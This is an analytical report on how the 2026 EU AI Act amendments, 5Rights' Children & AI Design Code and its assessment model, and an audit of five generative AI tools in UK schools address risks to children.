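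Once the proposal was in Parliament, the children's groups asked for exceptions in Eurochild's *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter of 23 February to the two lead committees. 5Rights is listed first among the signatories, which include 70 organisations and 14 individuals. They asked MEPs to exclude children's data from a new rule on detecting bias, keep the registration and transparency duties, ban "nudifying" tools (which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes), and leave the timetable unchanged for systems "likely to interact with or impact children". This time the broad test would only have preserved existing duties, so it would have cost companies much less than in 2021.

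The Omnibus is now law. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July. These are the main dates for children:

| Date | What applies |
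|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on nudifying tools and AI-generated child abuse material; the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as education and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as some toys |

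The signatories won most on nudifying tools. Article 5 now bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it offers a system for this purpose, or if its general-purpose image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards. This largely meets Kurian's objection to relying on labels. The ban will not directly apply to a classmate who makes such a picture, because the Act's rules for users exclude purely personal activity, so those cases remain a matter for criminal law and schools. The letter's request for criminal penalties also failed, since the Act leaves the type of penalty to member states.

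The campaigners won about half of what they wanted on registration. A provider may decide that a product covered by Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must still register the product in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty. The final law keeps it but no longer requires the provider to publish a summary of its reasons. A parents' group could see in the database that a company had exempted its school software, but not why. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment. The final law also gives companies with older systems four extra months to start marking AI-generated content, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

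The request to exclude children's data failed. The new Article 4a lets companies and public bodies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in many more AI systems than before, with no exception for children. The safeguards are fairly strict. Organisations may use sensitive data only if other data is inadequate for the task, may not pass it on, and must delete it afterwards. Parliament was probably right to refuse a complete exclusion, because without data on ethnicity, investigators may be unable to detect discrimination like that in the Dutch benefits case. The signatories' wider objection, to training AI on children's data, mostly concerns a separate proposal to amend data protection law.

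They also failed to prevent delays. Legislators postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months for all providers, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 9(9), the clause 5Rights had praised since 2021, therefore does not yet bind any provider. Even in December 2027, it will not apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells exam-marking software to state schools before then, and does not significantly change its design, will have until 2 August 2030 to comply, about nine years after the Commission published its first draft.

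## How 5Rights would have AI systems assessed

In December 2021, 5Rights proposed a duty to investigate AI systems and published a method for doing so. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University developed the method, a four-step model for examining automated decisions. In March 2025, 5Rights reworked many of its questions into the Children & AI Design Code, a voluntary procedure that companies carry out themselves.

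### The four-step model

A regulator using the model would reconstruct how a company built a system, and then look at what the system did to people.

| Step | Main questions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design goals | What problem did the designers want to solve, who defined it, and how did the goals change? | Interviews; product documents, emails and meeting notes |
| Data inputs | Which variables did they want, where did they settle for substitutes, and why did they choose these datasets? | Interviews and documents; code; samples of the data |
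| Model selection and execution | What does the model assume, what does it optimise for, and how much weight does it give each factor? | Interviews and documents; code; tests on real or synthetic data, including on the platform itself |
| Outputs and outcomes | Does the system work as intended, and how does it affect users and society? | Company records and code; user surveys and controlled experiments; social research |

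An output is what the system produces, such as an exam grade, and an outcome is its real-world result, such as a lost university place. 5Rights Foundation expected regulators to notice harm first at the outcome, the last step, so investigations would often work backwards. Investigators who found that a grading algorithm marked down pupils from poor areas might trace the problem to a dataset that used a school's past results as a substitute for a pupil's ability. Internal emails might then show that managers had cared most about keeping average grades steady.

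The emails matter because code shows what a system does but rarely why, and the ban in the draft AI Act seemed to depend on purpose. 5Rights thought publishing information was not enough, because companies can publish a great deal and still obscure the problem. It wanted regulators to examine genuine trade secrets in private and to employ social scientists as well as computer scientists.

Parts of the assessment model are dated. 5Rights published it 11 months before the release of ChatGPT, and many of the questions assume that a team picked a list of variables and a formula to combine them. 5Rights wrote that regulators could examine machine learning systems in the same way, which is true of their goals and test results. But the code of a large chatbot reveals little about what it will tell a lonely 13-year-old, so a regulator would have to rely much more on experiments and user studies.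 The model also has no pass mark, so a regulator could use it to find out why a company chose a dataset but not to decide whether the choice was acceptable.

### Which systems the Code covers

5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* requires the developer to answer these questions before and during the work. Its stages on intentions, data and development correspond closely to Tromble's first three steps. If the company kept honest records, a regulator who assessed the system later would have much less to reconstruct.

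Under the Code, an AI system impacts children if any of the following is true at some point in its life or supply chain:

- Its training data includes children's data, as when an image generator learns from photographs of children.
- It shapes children's experience of a service, for example by deciding when to send them notifications.
- Children are likely to engage with it directly or indirectly, by using a search engine or walking past a surveillance camera.
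- Its results are likely to affect children, as with software that chooses which groups to vaccinate.
- It influences adults' decisions about children, such as a teacher's view of a pupil's potential.

This is wider than 5Rights' 2021 test, which covered systems likely to interact with children or affect them. Almost any model trained on the open web would qualify because of its training data, even if no child ever used it. The list does fit the benefits algorithm, unlike the 2021 criteria about appealing content. A company that decides its system does not affect children must record the decision and review it if the intended use changes.

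All other systems must meet nine criteria. They must be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, and they must provide redress and uphold children's rights. Redress includes a way to appeal without logging in and a human to contact. Developmental appropriateness means a company cannot treat everyone under 18 alike, and 5Rights warns against assuming that younger children always face more danger. A 15-year-old uses more services than a five-year-old, with less supervision.

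5Rights' safety criterion is too strict as written. It requires that a system "does not create or amplify risks" to children's wellbeing, but even playgrounds create some risk. Elsewhere 5Rights accepts that a company may launch a system once it has reduced the risks to a "manageable level", which is presumably the standard it means to apply.

### Records, approval and stopping

The Code has nine stages, and a company may start at any of them and return to earlier ones. The company's executive leadership, including its chief executive, must give approval at nearly every stage.

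| Stage | Main task | What the leadership approves |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up the team, budget and decision process | The written record of the preparations |
| Intentions | State what the system is for and check this against the criteria | An Intentions Statement and an account of the assessment |
| Data | Audit the data for quality, bias and legality | The record of the assessment and any changes |
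| Development | Check and test the instructions that drive the system | Nothing listed |
| Deployment | Decide whether to launch | The launch report |
| Monitoring | Watch for new harms and log incidents | The monitoring plan |
| Transparency | Explain the system to children and outsiders | The transparency strategy |
| Redress | Let children and adults report problems | The reporting strategy |
| Decommissioning | Plan how to retire the system without harming children | The retirement plans |

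The gap at the development stage is odd, because that is when the company decides what the system will optimise for. The leadership sees the results in the launch report, but by then the company has spent most of the money.

A Senior Accountable Leader from the executive leadership runs the project day to day. The team must record its tests, its deliberations and every risk it finds, including those it considers too small to act on. The launch report must list the remaining risks and any disagreements within the team. The report would be valuable evidence in a later investigation, because a company would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen a danger its own staff had debated. 5Rights Foundation considers it best practice to publish the launch review but does not require it.

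The rules on stopping a project are strictest in its early stages. If a project's intentions carry too high a risk of breaching the criteria, the company must change those intentions or abandon the project. The makers of a synthetic pornography generator, for instance, would have to ensure that only adults could use it, or not build it. If the training data creates risks to children that the company cannot sufficiently reduce, it must not build the system. The wording is weaker for the development stage, when a company with unresolved risks "may need to cancel or delay launch". After launch, the company must have emergency plans, and it should redesign or retire a system that no longer meets the criteria.

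One of the Code's short case studies describes a video platform that has built a system to target advertisements for cosmetics, weight-loss products and cosmetic surgery at women and girls aged 13 to 30, especially those who watch videos on depressing themes. 5Rights suggests no adjustments and concludes that the project "as scoped is not viable".

### A social network wants more friends for its users

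The case study on friend suggestions is more typical, and covers a danger 5Rights had been warning about since 2021. In it, a social media service wants users to accept more of the accounts it suggests. It hopes to collect more data for advertising, keep people on the platform longer and sell more paid filters.

The company plans to tell its model to favour accounts that:

- post material similar to what the user watches during sessions of an hour or more
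- post material similar to anything the user has reacted to, even negatively
- use paid filters
- are likely to accept a follow request

It will include children's accounts, and it is not very sure which accounts belong to children.

Together, these instructions could introduce children to strangers, even though none of them refers to strangers. A man looking for children to contact would accept every request, so the last instruction would favour his account. A girl who left angry comments under one kind of video might get suggestions to follow the people who make it.

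5Rights Foundation's analysis in the Code finds five problems and suggests a response to each. The company should have considered safety earlier, so it should go back to the intentions stage. Its use of children's accounts may break the EU's Digital Services Act, so it should take legal advice and apply the same protection to children everywhere. The model may suggest children to strangers, so the company should write exceptions for children or leave them out. Some safeguards on private messages stop applying once a child follows an adult, so the company should stop treating a follow as a sign of trust. It should also establish users' ages more reliably or give everyone the highest protection.

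The point about private messages is the best part of the analysis. A team checking only the friend suggestions could miss the harm, because it arises when one feature switches off the protection in another.

5Rights calls all these changes "possible" mitigations, so a company could choose different ones. Its own leaders must make that choice. Leaving children out would be the simplest option, but it would also reduce the growth the project was meant to produce.

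### Who decides how much risk is too much

Under 5Rights' approach, the effort a company must make would depend on the risk to children, not the company's size. A small start-up with an image generator must guard against child sexual abuse images as thoroughly as a large company. A large company whose chatbot answers questions about parcel deliveries may need to do nothing beyond its existing legal duties. The number of children affected can still matter, since a company that reaches tens of millions of 16-year-olds may have to act differently from one that reaches a handful.

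The Code rightly does not accept a lack of resources as an excuse, because a child is no less harmed when the company responsible is small. But following the procedure costs money. The Code describes twelve roles, including experts in child development, testing, privacy and security. One person may fill several roles, and small firms may hire outsiders, but they must cover every skill. A large company can spread this cost over many products. For the developer of a harmless drawing app, the paperwork could cost more than any changes to the app. 5Rights' broad high-risk proposal had the same problem in 2021.

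A more serious weakness is that the company judges its own risks. The Senior Accountable Leader is supposed to argue for children even against the company's commercial strategy, but reports to the chief executive. Nobody outside the company has to approve a launch. Monitoring of high-risk systems must involve independent assessment, but the Code says only that independent experts "may be appropriate" for designing or overseeing a model's tests.

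The Code also sets few numerical limits on the leaders' judgement. Suppose the social network found that one friend suggestion in a thousand introduced a child to an unknown adult. Its executives might consider this manageable, but if the service made ten million suggestions to children a day, 10,000 of them would be such introductions. The Code does not set a limit on these. In another of its case studies, a chatbot that children use for schoolwork is typically right 85 to 99% of the time. The Code suggests improving the accuracy and adding a warning, but does not specify whether 85% would be good enough.

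A single threshold for every kind of AI would make little sense. 5Rights Foundation's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025) cites research on machine learning models in children's social care that were wrong about six in ten of the children they flagged and missed four in five of those at risk. The missed children look like a clear failure of reliability, but the false alarms are harder to judge without knowing how often social workers make the same mistake and what happens to a family after a warning. Regulators in each field could set sensible limits, but the Code would be more useful if it at least required companies to set their own before testing began. Companies can currently see the results before deciding what counts as acceptable.

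### Would developers follow it?

The Code uses the word "must" throughout, and 5Rights insists that companies cannot choose which parts to follow, but a company that ignores the Code faces no penalty. The Code's success therefore depends on developers who know about children's rights and have the time and money to act on them.

Pothong and Livingstone (2025), researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE), found in *Global developers’ insights into Child Rights by Design* that most of the developers they interviewed were unfamiliar with children's rights and with existing guidance. The developers understood child protection better than other rights, and cost and competing priorities limited what they could do. The study drew on interviews with 43 people in 15 countries, of whom 36 were developers and the rest academics or child rights experts. Nineteen of the interviews came from an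 earlier project in Europe and North America, which 5Rights funded, and 24 from a later one that extended the work to other regions for the UN Development Programme.

The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and LinkedIn, which may have attracted developers who were more interested in children than most. If so, the wider industry probably knows even less. The interviews were about children's rights in design generally and do not test the Code, which appeared after all the participants had been recruited. They do suggest that commercial incentives might make it work, because developers who hoped to sell in strictly regulated markets, especially Europe, had a business reason to pay attention to children's rights. A voluntary code gives them no such reason unless a regulator or a large customer asks for it.

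5Rights Foundation's *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025), which announced the Code's launch in Berlin on 18 March, called on companies to adopt the Code and legislators to build it into law. There is little sign of either so far. The Code's web page, 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, does not name any company, regulator or standards body that has adopted it. Some developers may be using it privately, but 5Rights would have good reason to publicise a well-known adopter.

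In September 2025, 5Rights offered the Code to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights as a model for legislation. It proposed that future UK law reflect the nine criteria and apply them to both public bodies and private companies. In its evidence, 5Rights did not cite any existing use of the Code.

5Rights has a better record with technical standards. IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 2089-2021, a standard for age-appropriate digital services whose title refers to the 5Rights principles. 5Rights Foundation's *IEEE analysis suggests growing global trend toward age appropriate design* also links those principles to IEEE 2089.1, a related standard on checking users' ages. The 2021 standard came out more than three years before the Code, so it was not based on the Code. But two directors from IEEE's standards arm contributed to the Code, and the Code's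 format of stated purposes and outcomes would suit a technical standard. If IEEE based a standard on the Code, outside auditors could certify compliance with it.

### Five AI tools in British schools

The Digital Futures for Children centre, which 5Rights and the LSE run jointly, has studied how AI products treat children in practice. Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025), in *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, examined five generative AI tools that pupils or teachers use in the UK. They walked through each product, compared the company's claims and privacy policies with what they saw, and used software that detects online trackers. They checked the tools in December 2024, February 2025 and August 2025. They also consulted 16 experts and held a workshop with young people aged 14 to 21.

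| Tool | Possible benefit | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Creativity and motivation | Emotional dependency; harmful or misleading content |
| Grammarly | Help with writing, especially for language learners | Handling of children's data that contradicts its own privacy commitments; inaccurate AI detection |
| MagicSchool AI | Less work for teachers | Commercial tracking by default, including by adult-site advertisers; unsafe chatbot responses |
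| Microsoft Copilot | Accessibility and less work for teachers | Advertising trackers active when a child used it; hidden filters |
| Mind's Eye | Artistic expression for disabled children | Biased suggestions; unclear data sharing |

Atabey and colleagues found limited evidence of educational benefits, and found that the companies had largely left children out of designing and evaluating the tools. 5Rights Foundation told Parliament that MagicSchool had allowed tracking cookies linked to pornography advertisers for users as young as 12. The tracking results are the most convincing, because anyone can repeat that kind of test. A basic check before launch should also catch this kind of failure.

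The study cannot show how common such problems are, because the researchers had no complete list of AI tools in British schools to choose from and picked products for which some evidence already existed. Character.AI was not designed for schools. AoIR's *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, an announcement to internet researchers, stated that all five tools shared children's data in ways that break data protection law. For Mind's Eye, however, the study's own summary mentions only "opaque data-sharing practices".

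The study is also not independent of 5Rights, which funded it. Kidron gave feedback, and Atabey and Livingstone had both contributed to the Code. Even so, they assessed the tools against the UN Convention and the older Age Appropriate Design Code, and MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* describes a follow-up that tests the same five tools against the Age Appropriate Design Code again. A practical reason for this is that outsiders can see trackers and chatbot replies, but not an Intentions Statement or a launch report unless the company publishes it. In Tromble's terms, they can study outputs and a little of the data, while the design goals and most of the model stay hidden. This is a good argument for giving regulators the powers of access that 5Rights wanted.

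The audit has had more documented influence on government than the Code. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures*, it was one of four pieces of evidence behind the Scottish Government's assessment of how its guidance on AI in schools would affect children's rights. The UK government, by contrast, has declined to introduce EdTech standards, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*. The same piece reports interim findings from new joint research with more than 450 children and teachers, which describe the effects of classroom technology as mixed and uneven.

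To address AI harms in Britain, 5Rights now puts much of its effort into existing law. *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues for stronger enforcement of the older code, which, unlike the new one, is enforced by a regulator. In September 2025, 5Rights complained to Parliament that the ICO had not issued a single fine in relation to that code in four years. The ICO has since fined Reddit and Imgur for failing to protect children's data, according to 5Rights' *Five years of the Children's Code*, and 5Rights wants the government to strengthen the code by putting it into primary legislation.
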